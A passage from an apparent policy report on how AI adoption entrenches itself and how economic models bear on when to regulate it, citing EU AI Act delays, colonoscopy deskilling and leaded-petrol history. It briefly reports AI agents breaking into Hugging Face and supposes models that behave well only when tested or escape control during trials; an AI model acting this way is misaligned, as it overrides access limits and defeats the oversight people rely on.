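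Money already spent has a similar effect on AI. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, earns $3 billion a year, and lasts for five years. A rule that halved its revenue would stop the project if it came before construction. If the rule came afterwards, the owner would keep the data centre running, because $1.5 billion a year would still cover the running costs. But the owner would lose $7.5 billion over the five years, and so would have a strong reason to fight the rule. Past investment should stop having this effect much sooner in AI than in coal power, where stations can last for 40 years or more, but only if companies stop making new investments. Anthropic's $417 billion in future leases suggests that they won't.

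Other systems also come to depend on AI. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims can probably replace it with a competitor's within weeks. But it would struggle to operate with no model at all if it had dismissed most of its claims staff and promised customers an answer within an hour. This dependence makes AI in general much harder to remove than any particular model, so a regulator could withdraw one dangerous product fairly easily as long as others could do the same work.

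People who stop doing a task may also get worse at it, and their successors may never learn it. Those who profit from a technology organise to defend it, as the AI companies did with their election spending. Customers can resist too, and a government that took ChatGPT away would certainly face objections from them. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item published by DoNews in December 2026, reports that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT.

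### How widely people, firms and governments use AI

IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier. In February it had 900 million. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI was claiming more than a billion active users by the end of July, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, while Facebook took more than eight years to reach that number.

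The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question from the production of goods and services to any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use is much higher among large firms, with a recent average of 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees, as calculated by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

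Yet more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The firms in the payment data are probably keener on technology than average. Some firms also pay for tools they rarely use, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap.

How entrenched AI becomes depends more on how much firms rely on it than on how many have tried it. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A firm that has noticed no effect from AI could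 presumably give it up without much trouble.

The survey predates the faster progress that Amodei describes, and its averages obscure the firms that have reorganised around AI. Anthropic, where Claude led about a quarter of research and development in August, would find it much harder to stop using AI than a typical manufacturer would.

Figures for governments are older and less informative. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before. The uses range from minor office tools to systems that affect people's rights, so it is impossible to tell from the total how many of the agencies could still do the work by hand.

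### Do people lose skills when they rely on AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

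The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had been in practice for an average of 28 years.

The fall was statistically significant, but AI may not have caused it. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, or record how long they spent inspecting each bowel. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. He also doubts that three months is long enough to lose a skill built over decades, and suggests that the doctors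 may only have changed their habits.

The finding is more believable because the later group of patients included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas. That difference alone should have raised the detection rate slightly. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, but that change was not statistically significant.

A Norwegian trial was more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a slightly different measure from the Polish one.

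| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% (AI still in use for other patients) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was taken away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and had got used to its help, and that the effect may fade once the software is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to unlearn, since AI hadn't improved their results. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

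The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study, which is weak support for a general claim that AI makes people forget how to work without it. But even a temporary loss of skill would make withdrawing AI more harmful. Zhou cites a summary of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8 percentage points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. If a hospital had both that gain and the loss seen in the Polish study, switching the software off would at first lower its detection rate by about 14 points. A regulator could reduce this drop by withdrawing the software gradually and letting the doctors practise without it.

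Every doctor in these two studies had performed colonoscopies without AI before using it. Someone who trains with the software from the beginning might never acquire the skill, so there would be no skill to regain. This could also affect people's ability to control AI. If young programmers never learn to check code without AI, a company may eventually have nobody who can tell whether its monitoring software has missed something.

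### Why the case for strong measures can weaken with time

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that the case for a strict rule can weaken even as evidence accumulates, because the rule may lose its effect faster than the evidence improves. Its example is a pandemic. Closing borders helps most when few people are infected, which is also when officials know least about the disease. Once the virus is everywhere, officials know far more, but closing borders achieves little.

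If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, there are 102,400 cases after 30 days. Acting a month earlier adds a month of restrictions, with each day adding about the same burden, while waiting lets the damage multiply. Kolt and colleagues think harm from AI could grow similarly where systems are closely connected. For example, a fault in a widely used trading program could spread through financial markets before regulators understood it.

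They therefore want regulators to act on incomplete information, tightening the rules as soon as early safety tests reveal a dangerous ability, before the full results arrive. Regulators would also have to work at the scale of the systems they oversee, which may mean using AI to monitor AI. That would make regulators dependent on AI too and entrench it further.

The pandemic comparison fits some dangers better than others. A botnet of the kind Amodei fears could double in size very quickly, but the number of chatbot users can't keep doubling, since three more doublings would take ChatGPT's user count past the world's population. Kolt and colleagues recognise that the argument depends on how connected a system is, and that AI in a closed setting probably carries less serious risks. They don't measure how fast the chance to regulate AI is shrinking.

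Even if AI is already everywhere, governments can still act early on future frontier models. Companies release new and more capable models every few months, and nobody yet depends on a model that a company has not trained. The argument that strong measures work only early is therefore not a reason for governments to give up on them and concentrate on limiting the damage, as it would be with a virus that has infected everyone.

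### Why did the EU postpone its rules?

The EU AI Act looks at first like a clear case of entrenchment defeating regulation. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and it became law in 2024. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline.

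The new date for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. The date for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts moves back 12 months, to August 2, 2028. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rules already in force stayed in place, including those for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT.

The official explanation for the delay is mainly practical. Companies were supposed to be able to show that they complied with the act by following detailed technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, after the rules were due to take effect. The Parliament approved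 the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), gives preventing legal uncertainty as the reason.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the act itself demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only postponed the problem. If she is right, companies will probably ask for another delay in 2027.

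Foreign competition also played a part. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the press release on the final vote by the member states' governments, presents the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe and cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. It doesn't mention the Trump administration, which had pressed the EU to loosen the act, but governments seldom admit giving way to such pressure.

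Adoption is the weakest of these explanations. If widespread use had forced the delay, the EU should have postponed the rules for general-purpose models first, because those models have by far the most users. Instead, it kept those rules on schedule and postponed rules for which companies had no standards to follow. The original date was hard to keep without those standards, and lawmakers probably chose a long delay over a temporary fix because they were worried about competitiveness.

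The delay could still entrench high-risk systems. The original act exempts most of those already on the market when its rules take effect, until their design changes significantly. If that exemption moves with the start date, companies have 16 more months to sell exempt systems. A bank that installs a loan-scoring system in November 2027 could then run it for years without having to comply with the new rules.

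The same law also tightened the rules in one area. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on "nudification" to a scandal over the chatbot Grok. Such tools were already in use, but the victims were easy to identify and few respectable companies wanted to defend the product. European lawmakers can evidently restrict AI after people have adopted it, at least when the harm is this clear.

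### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Governments have also removed technologies that were far more entrenched than AI is now. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made it died of lead poisoning in 1924, but American officials allowed sales to continue, and by the early 1970s nearly all petrol contained lead.

The United States phased out leaded petrol by starting with new cars. From 1975 most new models had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins a converter, so these cars needed unleaded petrol and filling stations had to sell it. Owners of old cars could keep buying leaded petrol for years, and demand fell as they scrapped their cars. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for road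 vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals faster. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, which they soon tightened into an almost complete ban.

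Leaded petrol and CFCs both had substitutes. Refiners could make good petrol without lead, and chemical companies could make other coolants. Only a few companies made each product. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it could expect to sell the replacements, so it had much less to lose from a ban than a company with nothing else to sell. Scientists could also measure the harm, as lead in blood or as ozone loss.

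Even so, acting late allowed lasting harm. Two generations breathed exhaust from leaded petrol, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica, which CFCs damaged, to recover fully until about the 2060s. These cases show that governments can ban a product even after it is widely used. They are less reassuring about a reversal of power, because neither lead nor CFCs could take away a government's authority to ban them.

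### AI in schools and DNA at Asilomar

In a recent reversal involving AI, the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

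Schools are an easy place to restrict AI after people have adopted it. Teachers still know how to teach without it, districts control the school computers, and pupils who write essays by hand don't face commercial competition. Districts have much less control over what children do at home. New York also blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023 and dropped the ban about four months later, so it is too early to say whether the new restrictions will last. Still, the restrictions show that an institution can step back from AI after its members have adopted it, provided it has kept its old way of working.

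Scientists acted much earlier with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Researchers first managed it in the early 1970s, and some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. For some experiments, the rules required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

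The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. The restraint proved stricter than necessary, but it did little harm. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, went on sale in the early 1980s. This fits Kolt and colleagues' point that the drawbacks of acting early are often modest and predictable.

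Asilomar worked partly because almost nobody had anything to lose. A fairly small community did the research, mostly with public money, and no company had customers waiting. The institution that wrote the guidelines also funded much of the work. A similar meeting of AI developers today would include people who had promised investors rapid progress, and any agreement to slow down might break antitrust law. The conference also excluded the public almost entirely from the decision, which Collingridge would have criticised.

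### Which AI rules does adoption make harder?

The American phase-out of lead suggests a distinction between withdrawing AI that people already use and limiting the next generation. Adoption makes withdrawal much harder. A law that recalled every model able to deceive people, as the Sanders-Casar bill might, would interrupt the work of many firms and annoy more than a billion users. Models that people have downloaded would be almost impossible to recall, because the copies would keep working after a ban, whereas a banned chemical disappears from the shops once the factories close.

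A limit on new models would let users keep everything they have now, just as the 1975 rules for new cars let Americans keep driving their old ones. People could use today's models in place of those that companies were forbidden to build. Few companies can train frontier models, and they rely on even fewer makers of advanced chips. In these respects frontier AI is rather like CFCs, and widespread adoption is a poor reason to think that governments have missed their chance to regulate it.

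Investment is a bigger obstacle to a limit on training new models than users are. Companies have ordered chips and rented data centres for models that do not exist yet, and they must pay for both even if a law forbids the training. Lawmakers could reduce the companies' opposition by announcing a limit before the next round of contracts, or by letting companies use the computers to serve existing customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

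AI differs most from lead and CFCs in how visible the harm would be. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face is easy to recognise once discovered, but a slow loss of human influence leaves no evidence as clear as a hole in the ozone layer. People might argue for years about whether it was happening, and by the time they agreed, the firms and agencies that had handed their decisions to AI might have no staff left who could take them back.

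Governments could find out how entrenched AI is before they need to know. A hospital, a tax office or an AI company could work without AI for one day each year, much as offices hold fire drills, and record what it could no longer do. This would cost far less than a ban. If a tax office found that it could no longer process returns by hand, it could retrain some staff while people who remembered how still worked there.

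## What economic models say about when to act

A yearly drill uses resources now but produces information that could prevent a worse mistake later. Economists study this kind of tradeoff with formal models, and an invented two-period example shows how most of them work.

Suppose a government must decide whether to adopt a new technology. Each period of use brings a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 30 if it is harmful. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, so the expected value of each period of use is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

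| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, irreversibly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, and time reveals the truth | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Adopt now, reversibly, and use reveals the truth | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Run an irreversible trial at one-tenth scale that reveals the truth | 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

A government that waits gives up an expected gain of 8 in the first period. But if it learns the truth by waiting, it avoids an expected loss of 12 (a 20% chance of losing 30 in each of two periods), so waiting is worth 4 more than adopting irreversibly. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

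Waiting has no such benefit if the government learns nothing in the meantime. It then faces the same gamble one period later and has lost the first period's 2. Waiting is better than irreversible adoption only if the chance of learning the truth by waiting is more than one in three. The choice also depends on how likely harm is. If the chance of harm were 10%, adopting at once would be worth 12 and waiting at most 9.

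Reversible adoption has the highest payoff because the government earns 2 while it learns whether the technology is safe, and can stop if it is harmful. The irreversible trial earns only 0.2 in the first period. In the second, the government expands if the technology is safe, which is worth 8 on average. If the technology is harmful, the government still bears a tenth of the loss, or 0.6 on average. The total is 0.2 + 8 − 0.6 = 7.6. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, such a trial is by far the best way to approach an irreversible step.

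Much of the disagreement over AI is about which row of the table applies. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits reversible adoption, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect an irreversible step that small trials could not prepare people for.

### When time alone reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast a society should adopt a technology if people learn about its dangers as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, people want to go back to the old one, but some sectors cannot, and they continue to suffer damage. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, because a more powerful tool does more harm when someone misuses it.

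In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster therefore makes it slightly less likely that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back (one half), times all the losses that would follow. Suppose the yearly damage would be three times the sector's output, and the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. At the start the two are equally good, so switching gains nothing, while the expected loss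 is about 96% of a year's output. After 40 years without a disaster, the new technology produces 27% more than the old one and the expected loss has fallen to about 19% of the old one's output, so the sector should switch.

Sectors with less to lose should switch earlier. Adoption therefore begins slowly, speeds up as people grow more confident, and takes about 40 years to reach the whole economy.

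A technology that improves faster should usually be adopted more slowly, because the possible damage also grows faster and delay matters less. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In this example, people value next year's output 4% less than this year's. Growth of 3.8% almost cancels that out, so the first year's output is only about 0.2% of the technology's total value, compared with 1.4% at the slower growth rate. Waiting a year to learn more therefore gives up little. The larger gains from a faster-improving technology can outweigh both effects, but only for a limited time early on.

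Private firms would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for a democracy. A uniform tax across sectors would slow adoption without correcting the order. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could correct it, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that, in their model, some ban of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone.

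The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI researchers, to allow for lesser disasters, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about all such values. A more basic problem is that quiet years are reassuring only if the danger could have appeared during them. Twenty quiet years with chatbots would be weak evidence about a superintelligence built in the twenty-first. This objection undermines the case for speeding up after a quiet period, but not the case for gradual adoption.

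### When people learn only through use

Waiting may reveal very little about a technology that nobody uses. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, therefore assumes that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. In this model, if half of all possible users adopt a harmful technology, the chance of discovering the harm by the next period is one in two.

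This favours faster adoption if people can stop later. If the chance of harm in the invented example rises to 30%, the first period of use loses 2 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30), so a government that could not learn anything from it should refuse. But adoption by everyone reveals whether the technology is safe, and the government can then continue only if it is, which is worth 7 on average (0.7 × 10). The total is 5, so the government should accept the early loss to get the information. The same reasoning holds up to a 40% chance of harm.

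If nobody can undo adoption, the chance to learn through use gives some governments a reason to adopt less and others a reason to adopt more. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of harm, the one-tenth trial was worth 7.6 because it was certain to reveal whether the technology was harmful. Under Gans's assumption, the trial has only a one in ten chance of exposing a harmful technology, and its value drops to about 2.7. A government that would otherwise have adopted fully then does best to adopt at two-thirds of full scale, which is worth about 4.7. A more pessimistic government, which puts the chance of harm at 26% and would otherwise have refused, should adopt at nearly half scale to learn.

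Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which people discover harm without using the technology widely. This is how learning works for Acemoglu and Lensman. The table shows how the chance to learn should change adoption in the first period, compared with a situation in which nobody can learn anything:

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
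| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower if they expect a net benefit, faster or unchanged if they expect net harm |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if they expect a net benefit, no change if they expect net harm |

The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. They are worse at predicting how people will respond. For example, a chatbot might discourage pupils at first by making their work hard to assess, but later help them by giving each one personal lessons. A short test could miss the later benefit.

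Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can notice and respond to while the damage is still limited. His argument for speed is much weaker for a reversal of power, because people might discover the harm only when they could no longer respond to it.

Two of Gans's other suggestions are useful whichever kind of learning applies. Governments could prepare defences in advance, which would reduce the damage from a mistake and so make it less urgent to learn quickly. They could also fund research on several AI designs. Otherwise, people might have no replacement for the dominant design by the time they discovered a fault in it. Collingridge recommended much the same.

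### Test, then release or withdraw

In the models discussed so far, the government chooses how much AI to adopt. In practice a company chooses, and it may honestly believe that its product is safer than the government thinks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) is mainly about this disagreement.

In one economic model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or first test it on a limited number of users, then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. A larger test is more likely to produce information, but it also exposes more people to harm. Without regulation, the developer may choose to run a test, but it will test on too many people and release the system too readily, because it bears only a small part of the harm to others and expects that harm to be small.

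Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm a product does to others. Suppose a company would earn $50 million from a release. The regulator expects $100 million of harm to other people, but the company expects only $10 million. If the tax equals whatever harm actually occurs, the company expects to pay $10 million and goes ahead, although the regulator expects society to lose $50 million overall. The threat of lawsuits has the same weakness because it deters only companies that expect to cause harm, which is a serious problem for Dickinson's reliance on courts.

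The regulator could instead tax developers for the harm it expects. The tax can stop a bad release, but it does not reliably lead developers to run tests of the right size, because developers with different beliefs would respond to the same tax with tests of different sizes. The regulator could adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs if it knew them, but developers would misstate their beliefs to pay less.

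Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct limits work better:

1. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows full release immediately.
2. Otherwise it allows a test and caps the number of users.
3. After the test, it permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system, depending on the results.

In their model this produces the best possible outcome, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Unlike a tax on actual harm, it also works when a company could not afford to pay for all the harm it might do.

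Some institutions already work roughly this way. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new financial products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since done the same. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group through Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release.

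The rule depends on people being able to withdraw a system after the test. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case, in which the regulator should permit a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. This seems too simple, because their special case gives the future no weight and therefore gives no value to information that could be used later. As the invented example shows, even an irreversible trial can be worthwhile if the government learns from it whether to expand.

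The test must also be informative, and it would not be if the model behaved well only when it detected that it was being tested. A cap on the number of users offers little protection against a system powerful enough to escape during the test.

### A limit on the speed of scaling

A company that trains a larger model every few months repeatedly decides how much further to go, rather than making a single decision to release. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that scales up a technology over time and cannot scale it down again. The company learns both by scaling up and by waiting. Scaling up risks going too far before the danger is clear, while waiting postpones the benefits. Some side effects may appear only at a large scale and after enough time has passed.

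The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than the public would be, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the losses. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or how willing it is to take risks.

The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale the technology by each date. The regulator updates the cap as new information arrives. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power, and its cap for the next six months is 120. The regulator might raise the cap to 200 if public tests go well, or leave it at 120 if they go badly. The company pays no tax while it stays under the cap.

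Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. In the first, the company's speed limit is the best path the regulator could choose, with the information it had, if it ran the company itself. Under this limit, the public can expect to do at least as well as it would with the regulator in charge, whatever the company knows privately and however willing it is to gamble. No other rule, including any tax, can guarantee more.

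The company would stay below the limit only if it had learned something worrying or saw a benefit in waiting to learn more. News that makes a reckless company slow down would make a more cautious public want to slow down too, so the company's private information can help the public but not hurt it.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its own rule. Some other rules offer the same guarantee at the start as the adaptive speed limit, but the regulator would later do better to replace them. A company that foresees this can change its behaviour to influence the replacement. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, only the adaptive speed limit both offers the best guarantee at the start and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

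These are strong results, but the guarantee covers only the worst case, so another rule might do better on average. It also assumes that the company is never more cautious than the public. If fear of lawsuits made a company scale up a useful technology too slowly, a speed limit would not help. A regulator that knows very little would choose a poor path to begin with, so the theorems strengthen the case for giving regulators good information.

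In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. They do not claim that AI already needs a speed limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under an adaptive limit, a regulator could have responded by keeping the cap low.

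### How much safety can extra time buy?

Waiting can reveal whether a technology is dangerous and also give researchers time to make it safer. Gan models the second effect directly, using estimates from the AI Futures Project, and asks whether a regulator can promise limits on both monthly risk and delay.

Gan starts from the project's estimate that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control) in the 18 months after AI has fully automated programming. Gan converts the 75% into a cumulative hazard, because hazards from different months can be added. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. For a chance of 75%, e^(−H) must equal 0.25, so H is ln 4, or about 1.39. If safety research halves the hazard throughout, H falls to 0.69 and the chance of catastrophe to 50%. Halving the hazard again reduces the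 chance to 29%.

Gan then works out the least time in which safety research could meet the limit on monthly risk:

1. The limit is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.
2. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit.
3. A 57-fold cut takes about 5.84 halvings, since 2 multiplied by itself 5.84 times is roughly 57.
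4. If companies put all their compute into safety research, each halving takes about 2.94 months. The whole cut therefore takes at least 17.2 months.

The regulator can allow 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay, which is about how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up. The cut takes 17.2 months under Gan's assumptions, so it fits within that limit. But if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the cut would take more than 34 months, and no rule could both achieve it and meet the limit. For the cut to fit, research must be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes.

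Companies also need compute to develop the AI model, so meeting this minimum is not enough. Gan proposes that they put all their compute into safety research for 12 months, then do the 18 months of development they would have done anyway. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after a year companies have four times as much. The same development then takes an eighth of their compute instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research.

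This plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is about 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is this small only because services are worth much more in the later years, when models are better and compute is more plentiful. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in leases could hardly survive two and a half years without customers unless somebody else paid its bills.

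If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, companies could spend 7.5 months on learning and serve some customers during development. The loss over five years would fall to 4.1%, and the risk would still be about 8%.

#### When slowing down makes things worse

Slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. Training a stronger AI model carries some risk, and every month in which a dangerous one exists adds more. Slowing down doesn't reduce the risk from training, and it adds months of exposure. If safety research achieved nothing, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%, and a lag on the models used for research would raise it to about 92%. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make AI safer, as Amodei argues.

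The timing of a pause matters less than one might expect. Under the model's main assumptions, a 12-month pause devoted partly to safety research works best at the start and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 15%. Waiting could be better if stronger models made safety research more productive and early lessons became outdated. But even if research became three times as productive and half of the early knowledge was lost, a pause that began after about nine months would reduce the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for one that began immediately. These estimates cover only the period after AI has automated programming, so they don't show whether a pause in 2023 would have been useful.

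#### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the year of permitted delay and the estimate that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the 40% estimate by treating the regulation as a 12-month pause, and concludes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. The two promises depend most on this figure, and nobody has tested whether it is even roughly right.

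Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates ranged from 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk doesn't change the 0.57 and 0.69, but only because Gan tightens the monthly limit in the same proportion. The pace of development matters more for customers. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss of services would rise from 13% to 43%.

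The calculation is most useful for showing what a regulator would need to know before promising anything. Quoting the 8% as a forecast would be unwise.

### Rivals, politics and enforcement

The regulators in these models want what is best for the public and change their rules when the evidence changes. Real regulators answer to politicians, and companies lobby both. Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem shows that a regulator with constant aims would keep to the speed limit, but a new government may have different aims. Guerreiro and colleagues mention the danger that large firms will shape the rules in their own interest, but leave it out of their calculations.

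The models also assume that companies obey. In Gan's model, companies follow the rule and the regulator measures the hazard accurately. A speed limit requires someone to observe how far a company has scaled, including in any data centres it wants to keep secret.

None of the five models includes a rival that makes its own choices. In Gan's model, the rival appears only as the 12-month limit on delay. Adding a second country to the invented example shows how much this omission can matter. If the technology is harmful and either country adopts it, both lose 30 in each period. Adoption is irreversible, and the countries learn over time whether the technology is harmful. If both wait, each can expect 8, as before. If one adopts at once, the other loses 12 on average from the harm, whatever it does. Waiting then brings it 8 − 12 = −4, while adopting immediately brings 16 − 12 = 4.

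Waiting is therefore a country's best choice if it expects the other to wait too, but its worst if it expects the other to go ahead. Waiting still has option value, but neither country can benefit from it without good evidence of what the other is doing.

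## Can any institution enforce such rules?

Somebody would have to collect the evidence that rival countries need about each other, and act on it. Suppose governments limit the computing power a company may use to train a model, and one company decides to exceed the limit.

To stop the company, an institution would need legal authority over it, including over models the company never sells. It would also need information from sources other than the company. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a regulator relying on the company's incident reports would not have known about the break-in during that time. The institution would also need staff who can read training records and recognise a false explanation, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments do.

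The penalty would have to outweigh the gain. If breaking the limit is worth $5 billion to the company and inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed $10 billion to deter it. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. An order to stop training would probably work better, because a company that expects to win a race might think almost any fine worth paying. But an institution with all these powers would know every leading company's secrets and could decide which ones succeed, so the law would have to limit the institution too.

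The US government could meet most of these conditions for American companies if Congress wanted it to, through the department Sanders and Casar propose or an existing agency. No institution has comparable authority over both American and Chinese developers.

### Proposals for an international agency

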